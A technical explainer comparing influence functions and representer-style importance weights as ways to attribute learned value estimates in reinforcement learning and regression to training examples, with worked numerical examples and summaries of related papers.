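# Influence functions and importance weights: two ways to attribute learned value estimates to training data

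## Value estimates, and two questions about the data behind them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a game or the current readings of a hospital patient. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly zero or negative) and moves to the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The state, action, reward and next state from one step together form a transition, the basic unit of data in the field.

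Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, so the agent needs a forecast of everything still to come. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The agent therefore has a mild reason to take the shorter route.

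The value function V gives the expected return for an agent that starts in a given state and follows a particular policy. The function Q gives the expected return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy. Nobody can calculate these functions exactly except in small problems with known rules, so programs learn approximations, called value estimates, from experience. The term also covers the output of a reward model, a network that learns to score a language model's answers.

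### Two ways to learn a value

The direct way is to let the agent act until the episode ends, record the return from each state it passed through, and fit a function that predicts those returns. This is ordinary regression, with states as inputs and returns as targets. When the program learns one episode at a time, the method goes by the name of Monte Carlo estimation, and each observed return G moves the estimate for its state a little way towards itself:

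V(s) ← V(s) + η[G − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The term in brackets is the target (what happened) minus the model's prediction. After training, this difference, computed with the fitted model's prediction, is the example's residual. A positive residual means the fitted model's prediction for that example is too low.

The other way is temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, which needs only a single transition. In place of the full return it uses the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, s′:

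V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracketed term is now the TD error. It serves as the residual, but its target is partly an estimate, because V(s′) is itself learned. Basing estimates on other estimates in this way is called bootstrapping.

The same experience can produce very different Monte Carlo and TD errors. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the current estimates are 0.5 for a state s and 0.6 for the state s′ that follows it. The agent moves from s to s′ for no reward, then collects a reward of 1, and the episode ends. The return from s is 0.9, so the Monte Carlo error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The TD target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the TD error is 0.04. Most of the Monte Carlo error comes from the second transition, where the reward of 1 exceeded the estimate of 0.6. TD learning will adjust the estimate for s to reflect that higher reward only after the estimate for s′ has risen.

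Both methods have drawbacks. Monte Carlo estimates vary widely between samples, as Murphy explains, because each return adds up many random rewards, and the program cannot learn until the episode ends. TD learning avoids both problems. It converges to the correct values under suitable conditions when each state has its own table entry, but it can diverge with nonlinear models such as neural networks. Bootstrapping also makes it harder to trace an estimate back to its data, because a transition can affect a state's estimated value through the estimates of later states.

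### Two questions

Suppose a trained model gives a state a value of 0.25. Someone relying on that number may want to know which training examples it came from, if only to check whether one of them is a recording error. There are at least two ways to ask this question, and they lead to different scores.

One question is how the estimate would change without a given training example. The example's influence is the estimate with the example in the training data minus the estimate without it. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, describes the general problem as finding how the trained model would have changed if a training point had been removed, reweighted or modified. The comparison is simplest when the rest of the data stay the same. This is true of a fixed dataset, but not when an agent goes on to collect new data with the policy it has just learned.

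One can also ask: *how badly does the fitted model miss this example?* That is a question about the residual, and the answer is an importance weight:

importance weight of example i = c × (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

where yᵢ is the training target, ŷᵢ is the model's fitted prediction for that example, and c is a positive constant, the same for all examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, obtained such weights from a representer theorem, a result that writes a prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. Their weight is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, times a constant. If the loss is half the squared error, minus its derivative is exactly yᵢ − ŷᵢ, which is why a formula about derivatives comes down to a prediction error.

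An influence is defined for a pair consisting of a training example and a value estimate, so the same transition may raise the value of one state, lower the value of another and leave a third unchanged. An importance weight is defined for the training example alone. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) calls it the "global importance" of a training point for this reason, and distinguishes it from "local importance", which measures how similar the training point is to the point whose prediction is being explained. A model trained on 1,000 examples and queried at 50 states has 1,000 importance weights and 50,000 influences.

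Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has no definite meaning until one has chosen which behaviour of the model to measure, what to do to the example, and how training responds. They tested this on a regularised logistic regression model that classifies small images of clothing. Such a model has a single best fit, so they could calculate the altered models accurately, and approximation error could explain little of any disagreement between rankings. The ranking of training examples changed when they gave examples extra weight instead of removing them, and when they measured the model's raw score for a class instead of its loss. In the definition above, the behaviour is the value estimate, the intervention is removal, and the response is a complete refit to the remaining data. First-order influence, which takes less compute, is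 the rate at which the estimate changes as the example's weight in the training loss changes slightly.

Influence here is the estimate with the example minus the estimate without it, so a positive influence means that the example raises the estimate. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the same order. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) uses the reverse order, as does *CUPID* (2025), a method for selecting robot training data, when it defines the effect of leaving an example out. The convention of Li and colleagues also gives the opposite sign when the intervention is removal. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) instead uses positive influence to mean that an example improves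 some measure of quality, such as the loss on a test case. An example that raises an estimate that is already too high would have negative influence under the survey's convention and positive influence under the one used here.

### The simplest case: an average of returns

Suppose an agent starts four times from the same state and gets returns of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The natural estimate of the state's value is the mean, 0.25. This is the simplest case of regression, since the mean is the single number with the least total squared error. Both scores are easy to calculate by hand here.

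Write m for the mean of n returns. The returns add up to nm, so without return Gᵢ the mean would be (nm − Gᵢ)/(n − 1). The influence of Gᵢ is the old mean minus the new one:

m − (nm − Gᵢ)/(n − 1) = (Gᵢ − m)/(n − 1)

The numerator on the right is the residual of Gᵢ, so for an average, influence is the prediction error divided by n − 1.

| Return | Residual | Mean without it | Influence on the mean |
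|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (each of three) | −0.25 | 0.333 | −0.083 |
| 1 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.25 |

Removing the single success lowers the value estimate to zero, while removing any one failure raises it by about 0.083. The residuals have the same ratio, three to one with opposite signs, so an importance weight ranks the four returns in the same order as influence does, whatever the constant c. First-order influence also has this ratio, since for an average it equals (Gᵢ − m)/n, which is 0.1875 for the success and −0.0625 for each failure. The agreement doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The formula that Gottesman and colleagues derive for a weighted average of returns reduces to the one above, with the sign reversed, when all the weights equal 1.

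Residuals would be a convenient substitute for influence if the two generally matched, because the fitted model gives all the residuals at once, while computing influence appears to require fitting a new model for each example. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that several early methods for finding outliers in linear regression chose the example with the largest absolute residual, which is the most likely outlier if outliers come from a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. Cook and Weisberg later proved that under other assumptions, such as a shift in the variance, the most likely outlier need not have the largest residual.

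The average is a special case because all n returns count equally, so the same divisor, n − 1, applies to each, and because there is only one estimate to explain. If a second state had its own separate average, a return there that the model predicted very badly would have a large importance weight but no influence on the value of the first state. Real models fall between these extremes. Their training examples share some parameters and affect them unequally, and most of what follows concerns how the two scores differ as a result.

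### Three things called "importance"

An importance weight here is a scaled prediction error with a sign. Two older quantities in reinforcement learning often go by the same or nearly the same name.

The first is the sampling ratio, which is used to evaluate one policy with data that another policy collected. It is the probability of the data under the policy being evaluated, divided by their probability under the policy that collected them. If the policy being evaluated would take a recorded action with probability 0.8, and the policy that collected the data took it with probability 0.2, the ratio for that action is 4. Papers routinely call this ratio an importance weight or an importance sampling weight. It does not depend on how accurately the model predicted the outcome.

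The other is the replay priority. Many agents store their transitions and train on them repeatedly, and the priority sets how often the agent replays each one. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the priority as a measure of a transition's importance, ideally the amount that the agent, in its current state, can learn from it. Since nobody can observe that amount directly, the paper substitutes the absolute TD error. This comes close to an importance weight, but it drops the error's sign, and it changes during training as the agent revisits its transitions.

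Schaul and colleagues also use "importance-sampling weights" in the same algorithm, to correct the bias that comes from replaying some transitions more often than others. These weights shrink as the replay probability grows. If we treat the four returns from before as one-step episodes, their TD errors and residuals coincide. With priorities strictly proportional to the absolute error, the program replays the success half the time and each failure one time in six. The full correction then gives an update from the success one third the weight of an update from a failure. The success is thus the most "important" of the four when measured by priority, but the least when measured by importance-sampling weight. Both usages remain current, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them side by side in the same way.

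Terminology is also unsettled in the literature on tracing predictions to data. Papers often use similar language for different objects, as Rege observes of work on learners that gather their own data. Gottesman and colleagues divide the absolute influence of a transition by the absolute value estimate and describe the result as a notion of "overall importance", although it is influence in the sense used here. Yeh and colleagues use "representer value" sometimes for the weight alone and sometimes for the weight multiplied by similarity. Hammoudeh and Lowd list this method among the ways of estimating influence, but also say that its weights capture global importance. In control theory, Munos and Moore used "influence" in 2002 for the change in a value function when the reward at a particular state changes. The "Bellman residual" in Murphy's overview is the gap between the two sides of the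 equation that the true value function satisfies, not the residual of a training example. It averages over all possible next states, whereas a TD error uses the one next state that occurred.

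## How an importance weight is computed

A value estimate for one state is usually based on returns from other states. An agent may never have started from a particular position in a game, for example, so the model has to generalise from similar positions. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs as a number. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), equals 1 when the distance d between the inputs is zero and falls towards 0 as d increases, at a rate set by the constant ℓ. Another common kernel is the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ(x) is a feature vector, a list of numbers describing x.

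A valid kernel is symmetric, and the matrix K of similarities between any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. Every such kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, which may be infinitely long, as they are for the Gaussian kernel. Each kernel also defines a space of functions and a norm ‖f‖, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) describes kernel ridge regression as a search of this space for a smooth function with a small mean square error. The solution is also the average prediction of Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method, so the weights derived below apply to both methods.

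### From errors to weights

Take n training states x₁, …, xₙ with returns y₁, …, yₙ. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimises

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (λ/2)‖f‖²

The first term penalises errors on the training data. The second penalises roughness, and the positive constant λ sets the balance between them. In terms of features, f(x) = w·φ(x) for some vector w, and ‖f‖² is the squared length of w. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero:

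−Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) φ(xᵢ) + λw = 0

Solving for w gives a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors:

w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), with αᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ

Taking the inner product of both sides with φ(x) turns this into a formula for any prediction:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The coefficient αᵢ is the importance weight. It is the example's residual divided by λ, so the constant c in the earlier definition is 1/λ.

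The representer theorem guarantees a solution of this form even when the feature vectors are infinitely long. Its proof relies on the reproducing property, which is that the inner product of f with the function k(xᵢ, ·) equals f(xᵢ). *Emulating the First Principles of Matter* (2020) uses this property as one of the two conditions that define the function space. Any candidate f is the sum of a part built from the functions k(xᵢ, ·) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at every training state. A nonzero remainder therefore adds to the norm without improving the fit, so the best function has none.

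The formula for αᵢ contains f(xᵢ), which depends on all the weights. Substituting the representer form for f(xᵢ) gives a system of linear equations, (K + λI)α = y, where I is the identity matrix. Solving this system gives the weights.

In a case with two training examples, the agent got a return of 1 from state x₁ and 0 from state x₂. Each state has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and λ is 0.5. The equations give α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = −0.25. The fitted values are 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 for x₁ and 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.125 for x₂, so the residuals are 0.375 and −0.125. Dividing each residual by λ gives the same two weights.

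### Other losses and other constants

The same step of setting the derivative to zero works for any differentiable loss, not only squared error, and gives a weight proportional to minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. With the logistic loss, which is standard for yes-or-no predictions, that quantity is again a prediction error, the label minus the predicted probability. If an example is labelled 1 and the model gives it probability 0.3, its weight is proportional to 0.7.

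The constant factor in an importance weight depends on how an author writes the objective. Yeh and colleagues average the loss over n examples and use the penalty λ‖w‖². Hammoudeh and Lowd halve the penalty, and note that λ must then be twice as large to describe the same model. *Componentwise Least Squares Support Vector Machines* puts the regularization constant on the error term instead of the penalty, and also gets weights proportional to the errors.

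| Objective | Importance weight |
|---|---|
| ½ Σ error² + (λ/2)‖f‖² | error/λ |
| average loss + (λ/2)‖f‖² | −(loss derivative)/(nλ) |
| average loss + λ‖f‖² | −(loss derivative)/(2nλ) |
| ½‖f‖² + (γ/2) Σ error² | γ × error |

None of these constants changes the ranking within one model, and a change of sign does not affect a ranking by absolute size. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026), three attribution scores computed from the same inner products and residuals rank examples identically by absolute size, and the negative constant in the representer-style score only reverses its sign. Comparing raw weights between two models is less safe, because λ and n may differ.

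### Global weight, local similarity

In the representer form, each training example xᵢ contributes αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) to the prediction for a query x, where αᵢ is the example's global importance and k(xᵢ, x) is its local importance. An example contributes a lot only if the model has a large error on it and it is similar to the query.

Yeh and colleagues applied this decomposition to neural networks and named the method representer point selection. They treat the layers before the last as a fixed function that produces features, and the last layer as a linear model on those features. Their theorem requires a squared penalty on the last layer's parameters, and it requires training to have reached a point where the derivative of the training objective is zero. They call a training example "excitatory" if it contributes positively to a class score and "inhibitory" if it contributes negatively.

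Many networks were trained without such a penalty. For these networks, a new last layer is trained, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the new layer's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original outputs. But because the new layer is trained on those outputs rather than on the labels, an example's weight measures how far the new layer's output is from the original network's output, not how far the original network's output is from the label.

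One of their experiments tested whether the weights could help find labelling mistakes. They took photographs of automobiles and horses, flipped 40 percent of the labels, and trained a logistic regression classifier, which reached a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated user then checked and corrected examples in order of absolute weight. This found as many wrong labels as ordering by influence functions did, and led to higher test accuracy. Both orderings did better than a random one. The task suits a score based on prediction error because the model is likely to fail to predict a wrong label.

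Another experiment was a search for the source of particular mistakes. A network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and carried the other animal's label. The paper suggested cleaning out such images or allowing several labels per image. The contributions alone cannot show whether a network retrained after either change would still make the 12 errors.

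Speed was the method's main selling point in 2018. After a one-off 7 seconds of fine-tuning, scoring all CIFAR-10 training examples for one test image took an average of 0.10 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a later algorithm that narrowed the gap by making influence functions three to four orders of magnitude faster.

The division into a weight and a similarity also holds under other penalties. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-Dimensional Models* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the squared penalty with one that sets many parameters of a linear model to exactly zero. The formula for the weight stays the same, but the similarity now counts only the features whose parameters are not zero.

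### Axioms for the product form

Tsai and colleagues, in their work on generalized representers, approached the product from the other direction. They asked which properties any score φ(i → x), for the effect of training example i on the prediction at x, ought to have. Five of their axioms are:

- Continuity: a tiny change in the query changes the score only by a tiny amount.
- Self-explanation: an example that has no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
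- Symmetric zero: if two examples each affect their own predictions, and the first has no effect on the second, then the second has none on the first.
- Symmetric cycle: multiplying the scores around a closed loop of examples gives the same product in either direction.
- Irreducibility: the matrix of scores among any set of training examples has a determinant that is not negative.

They prove that a score satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has the form αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), for some weights αᵢ and some continuous positive-definite kernel K. The product form comes mainly from the cycle axiom. For such a score, dividing φ(i → j) by φ(j → i) cancels the similarity K(xᵢ, xⱼ) and leaves αᵢ/αⱼ. One can compare the weights of two distant examples by multiplying these ratios along a chain of examples between them, and the cycle axiom ensures that every chain gives the same answer.

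The irreducibility axiom fits awkwardly with signed weights. For a single example, it requires the example's score on its own prediction to be nonnegative. An example with a negative residual has a negative weight and violates this condition, even though the theorem allows any real αᵢ. The product form is better understood as a useful common description of many scores than as a proof that prediction errors are the right weights.

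Tsai and colleagues show that this description also fits the classical influence function, with prediction errors as weights and a different kernel. The axioms therefore cannot be used to choose between a representer contribution and first-order influence.

They give three ways to compute the weights once someone has chosen a kernel. With squared error they work as follows:

1. The *surrogate derivative* comes from fitting a kernel model to imitate the trained network. The weight is the network's output minus the imitation's output, divided by nλ.
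2. The *target derivative* needs no imitation. The weight is the label minus the trained network's own output.
3. *Tracking* adds up the example's errors over the course of training. Each time the example appears in a batch, its current error, times the learning rate and divided by the batch size, goes into the total.

The differences matter most for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly. Its target derivatives are all close to zero, but tracking still picks up the examples that took a long time to learn.

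Tsai and colleagues compared the three on small convolutional networks trained for two-way classification: two handwritten digits (MNIST), aeroplanes and automobiles (CIFAR-10), toxic and non-toxic comments, and two categories of news (AGnews). For each test case, they removed the training examples with the most negative scores, up to 10 percent of the data in steps of 2 percent, and retrained. If a score is good, removing these examples should raise the network's output for that case. The table gives the average rise over 500 combinations of network and test case for images and 2,000 for text. The kernel throughout is the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how the network's output for each depends on its parameters.

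| Way of computing the weight | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate derivative | 1.88 | 2.27 | not run | not run |
| Target derivative | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Tracking | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Tracking did best on all four datasets. The paper's tentative explanation is that the loss flattens out by the end of training, so its final derivatives carry less information. Among the kernels used with tracking, the influence-function kernel scored highest on the image sets (3.66 and 3.46), and the neural tangent kernel scored highest on the text sets. The original representer point method scored 2.51 and 1.65 on the image sets, but 0.37 and 0.86 on the text sets.

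The models had at most 1.6 million parameters, which was small even in 2023. The experiment used retraining to evaluate the scores, so it shows how well each product picks out a group of examples with a large joint influence. It does not test the weights alone, because every score includes a similarity.

### Contributions that add up to the prediction

The contributions αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) sum exactly to f(x). Tsai and colleagues call this property efficiency and list it separately from the five axioms, because it can hold exactly only if the model is a weighted sum of kernel functions at the training points. The identity describes one fitted model. It does not determine what the model would estimate if it were refit without one of the examples, even though the decomposition looks like an explanation of where an estimate came from.

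The two-example model illustrates the gap. Let state s have similarity 0.8 to x₁ and 0.6 to x₂, and let state t have similarity 0.8 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The estimates are 0.45 for s and 0.60 for t. Refitting without the second example changes α₁ from 0.75 to 0.667. Refitting without the first leaves only the example with a return of 0, so every estimate becomes 0.

| | Contribution at s | Influence at s | Contribution at t | Influence at t |
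|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example (return 1) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second example (return 0) | −0.15 | −0.083 | 0 | +0.067 |
| Sum | 0.45 | 0.367 | 0.60 | 0.667 |

The second example's term in the sum is zero, yet removing the example from training lowers the estimate at t from 0.60 to 0.533. Its return of 0 holds down the prediction for x₁, which makes the error there larger and so gives the first example more weight. The second example affects the estimate at t only through the first example's weight, so its own term doesn't show the effect.

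A pair's contribution can also be much larger than its influence on the estimate. Take the four returns of 0, 0, 0 and 1 from a single state, with k = 1 for every pair. At λ = 1 the estimate is 0.2, with the success contributing 0.8 and each failure −0.2. At λ = 0.01 the estimate is 0.249, with the success contributing about 75 and each failure about −25. Removing the success would lower the estimate to zero in both cases, so its influence is 0.2 in the first and 0.249 in the second. The contributions are roughly 100 times larger at λ = 0.01 because the model divides its residuals by a smaller λ, but the estimate changes little because they almost cancel.

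The weights need not be unique. In the example with four returns, giving every return a weight of 0.05 at λ = 1 also produces an estimate of 0.2, and the same function everywhere, but the weights no longer separate the success from the failures. The weights are not unique whenever the matrix K is singular, for instance when two training inputs are identical. Tsai and colleagues prove that one can then add certain vectors to α without changing any prediction. They choose the weights given by the loss derivative, which is a sensible convention, but other weights add up to the same prediction.

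A prediction also has other exact decompositions. In the two-example model, the estimate for s equals 0.45 × y₁ + 0.25 × y₂, a weighted sum of returns instead of errors. Here the first example contributes the whole 0.45, and the second contributes nothing because its return was 0. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* computes contributions this way, multiplying recorded outcomes by weights that depend on the query. In a controlled test of how individual cases support a choice between two actions, the correlation of these contributions with the reference was 0.57 higher than that of a representer-style score. The paper notes that its reference measures this support, whereas residual-based scores are aimed at changes associated with training examples.

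A representer contribution is proportional to the change in the fitted model's prediction at x after one further gradient step on example i alone. With learning rate η, the prediction changes by η(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))k(xᵢ, x), which is the contribution times ηλ. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* makes the general point that similarity scores can be interpreted exactly as the effect of one local update, while leave-one-out scores describe removal followed by retraining. This single step does not refit the model to the other examples, and that refitting caused the difference between the two columns for t.

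Researchers can compute both measures. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses representer contributions to trace the concepts in an image-recognition network to its training photographs. The paper cautions that a large contribution does not necessarily mean a large influence on the fit. The researchers therefore also remove all the photographs of one animal at a time, refit the simple classifier that detects the concept, and measure how the classifier's performance changes.

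### When a zero weight is conclusive

Support vector machines are kernel models that give many training examples a weight of exactly zero. In the regression version, the loss is zero for any error smaller than a tolerance ε and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it. Examples within the tolerance have zero weight, and those with non-zero weight are the support vectors. *Kernel Methods for Surrogate Modeling* (2019) describes this as built-in sparsity and notes that the regularisation parameter caps the weights. An example far outside the tolerance has the same absolute weight as one just outside it, so the weight is no longer proportional to the error.

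Removing an example with zero weight from such a model changes nothing. The fitted function is optimal because the pull of the training errors balances the pull of the penalty. An example inside the tolerance exerts no pull, so the balance holds without it. The objective has only one minimum, so refitting returns the same function. This assumes that the penalty keeps its strength relative to each remaining example. If the objective averages the loss, dropping an example slightly raises the share of all the others, and λ must be adjusted to match.

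The argument also covers squared error, but there it applies only to examples that the model fits perfectly. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) describes the least-squares variant as the exact counterpart of ridge regression, and observes that it uses every sample except those with no error. To get a smaller model, Suykens and colleagues repeatedly deleted the 5 percent of samples with the smallest weights. *Sparse Algorithm for Robust LSSVM in Primal Space* (2017) criticises the amount of computation this takes, since the model has to be retrained after every round. The deleted weights are small but not zero, so each deletion changes the errors of the remaining samples.

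*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) uses exact zeros in neural networks by replacing the last layer with a support vector machine trained on the network's features. Only examples in the margin, the zone around the boundary between classes, receive any attribution, and a setting controls how many examples do. The guarantee about removal then holds for the replacement layer with its features fixed, but not for the original network retrained from scratch.

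Even in an ordinary support vector machine, removing an example with non-zero weight may not change the model's predictions. Suppose two identical examples lie at the edge of the tolerance and have non-zero weights that add up to less than the maximum for one example. Removing one raises the other's weight to that total and leaves every prediction the same. Removing both may change the model, and examples that had zero weight may become support vectors.

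## How influence is computed

In linear and ridge regression, a single fit is enough to compute the influence of every example, because a short formula uses that fit to give the exact result of refitting without each one.

### Exact deletion

The weights of kernel ridge regression solve (K + λI)α = y, so each weight is a linear function of the returns, and so is every prediction:

f(x) = Σⱼ Sₓⱼ yⱼ

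The coefficient Sₓⱼ is the target response. Raise the return yⱼ by one unit, refit, and the estimate at x moves by Sₓⱼ. In terms of feature vectors,

Sₓⱼ = φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(xⱼ), with H = Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ + λI

Ordinary linear regression is the case λ = 0. The target responses depend only on the training states, the query and λ, because the returns do not appear in this expression. An example's leverage, Sⱼⱼ, is how much its prediction changes per unit change in its own return, and it lies between 0 and 1. If the leverage is 0.9, raising the return by 1 raises the fitted value by 0.9.

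To find the effect of deleting example j, let f₋ⱼ be the function fitted to the other examples. Now put the example back with a made-up return equal to f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), the value that f₋ⱼ already predicts there. An example with no error does not affect the fit, so f₋ⱼ is still the best function. Deleting an example therefore has exactly the same effect as moving its return from yⱼ to f₋ⱼ(xⱼ). Since predictions are linear in the returns,

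f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x) = Sₓⱼ [yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(xⱼ)]

The bracket is the error on example j of a model that never saw it. To express it through the ordinary residual rⱼ = yⱼ − f(xⱼ), set x = xⱼ. The bracket then equals rⱼ plus Sⱼⱼ times itself, which makes it rⱼ/(1 − Sⱼⱼ). The influence of example j on the estimate at x is

Sₓⱼ rⱼ/(1 − Sⱼⱼ)

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) derive an equivalent result in *The Memory Perturbation Equation* using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change. For an average of n returns, each target response and leverage is 1/n, so the influence formula reduces to the rⱼ/(n − 1) found earlier.

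In the two-example model, both examples have a leverage of 0.625. The formula gives the same influences as refitting did:

| | Residual | Residual/(1 − leverage) | Response at s | Influence at s | Response at t | Influence at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example (return 1) | 0.375 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second example (return 0) | −0.125 | −0.333 | 0.25 | −0.083 | −0.20 | +0.067 |

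In this model, the importance weight of example j is rⱼ/λ, so its influence is that weight multiplied by λSₓⱼ/(1 − Sⱼⱼ). The multiplier varies with both the example and the state being valued.

### Cook's distance

Statisticians worked with the same ingredients long before machine learning took them up. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted one number for the effect of each data point on a whole regression. Residuals and leverages were already in use, but an analyst with two numbers per point had no clear rule for combining them. Cook's measure, now known as Cook's distance, is

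Dⱼ = (tⱼ²/p) × Sⱼⱼ/(1 − Sⱼⱼ)

where p is the number of parameters and tⱼ is the studentized residual, the residual divided by its own standard error. The same number comes from squaring the influence of example j on each training prediction, adding up the squares and dividing by p times the estimated noise variance.

Very different points can have the same Cook's distance. With a noise variance of 1, a point with a residual of 0.32 and a leverage of 0.9 has about the same distance as one with a residual of 4.5 and a leverage of 0.25. In Cook's example with American employment data for 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest studentized residual, but deleting 1951 changed the regression most.

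Cook also adapted the measure to a single prediction by dividing the squared influence by the estimated variance of that prediction. On this scale, deleting an example affects the prediction at its own input at least as much as any other prediction. If that effect is small relative to the prediction's standard error, the effect on every other prediction is also small relative to its own standard error. *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) gives the unsquared effect on one prediction in the form derived above.

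### First-order influence for other losses

The exact formula relies on predictions that are linear in the targets. Logistic regression and neural networks lack this property, but calculus still gives the effect of a small change. Give every example a weight wᵢ in the training objective:

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) + R(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ for the loss on example i and R for the penalty. All the weights start at 1, and deleting example j means lowering wⱼ to 0. The derivation has four steps:

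1. At the trained parameters, the gradient of the objective is zero: Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ) + ∇R(θ) = 0. This is the stationarity condition.
2. If wⱼ changes slightly, the parameters must shift to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to wⱼ gives ∇ℓⱼ + H ∂θ/∂wⱼ = 0, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective.
3. The parameters therefore move at the rate ∂θ/∂wⱼ = −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ.
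4. Let g be the gradient of the value estimate at x with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the estimate changes at the rate

Iₓⱼ = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ

This rate is the example's first-order influence. The loss gradient ∇ℓⱼ measures how the example pulls on the parameters, g measures how the parameters affect the estimate, and the inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the objective. Koh and Liang, who brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), interpret the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. An example has more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction where the rest of the data vary little, because moving them that way raises the total loss on the other examples only slightly.

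*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) averages the loss over n examples instead of summing it. Deleting an example then changes its weight by −1/n, but the estimated effect is the same. For each value estimate, a program solves the system Hu = g once and then takes the inner product of u with each example's loss gradient, so scoring more examples requires more inner products but no additional solves.

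Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex objective. Neural network training often stops short of a minimum, and then H may have negative eigenvalues or no inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual fix, which is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and add a small positive constant to its diagonal.

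### From a small change to a deletion

For a linear model with squared error, ∇ℓⱼ is −rⱼφ(xⱼ), and first-order influence is Sₓⱼrⱼ, which is the exact formula without the division by 1 − Sⱼⱼ. The two differ because the estimate doesn't change at a constant rate as the example loses weight. Nickl and colleagues show in their appendix that removing a fraction ε of the weight lowers the estimate by Sₓⱼrⱼε/(1 − εSⱼⱼ). As the weight falls, the example's error grows, and each further cut has a larger effect. At a leverage of 0.625, the estimate changes about seven times as fast at the end of the removal as at the start.

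For the first example in the two-example model, first-order influence at s is 0.169, but the true influence is 0.45. The gap widens as the model fits its data more closely. With λ = 0.01 instead of 0.5, removing the first example would lower the estimate at s from 0.66 to zero, but first-order influence is only 0.009. The leverage Sⱼⱼ is now 0.987, so the residual is tiny. Dividing the residual by 1 − Sⱼⱼ, which is also tiny, would correct for this, but first-order influence omits that division.

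Leverage also helps explain a finding of *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), that first-order influence is comparatively inaccurate in high-dimensional models. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage approaches 1 as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples. The paper's rescaled scores estimate the effect of each deletion by taking one Newton step on the objective without that example. In linear regression, this step exactly restores the division by one minus the leverage that first-order influence omits.

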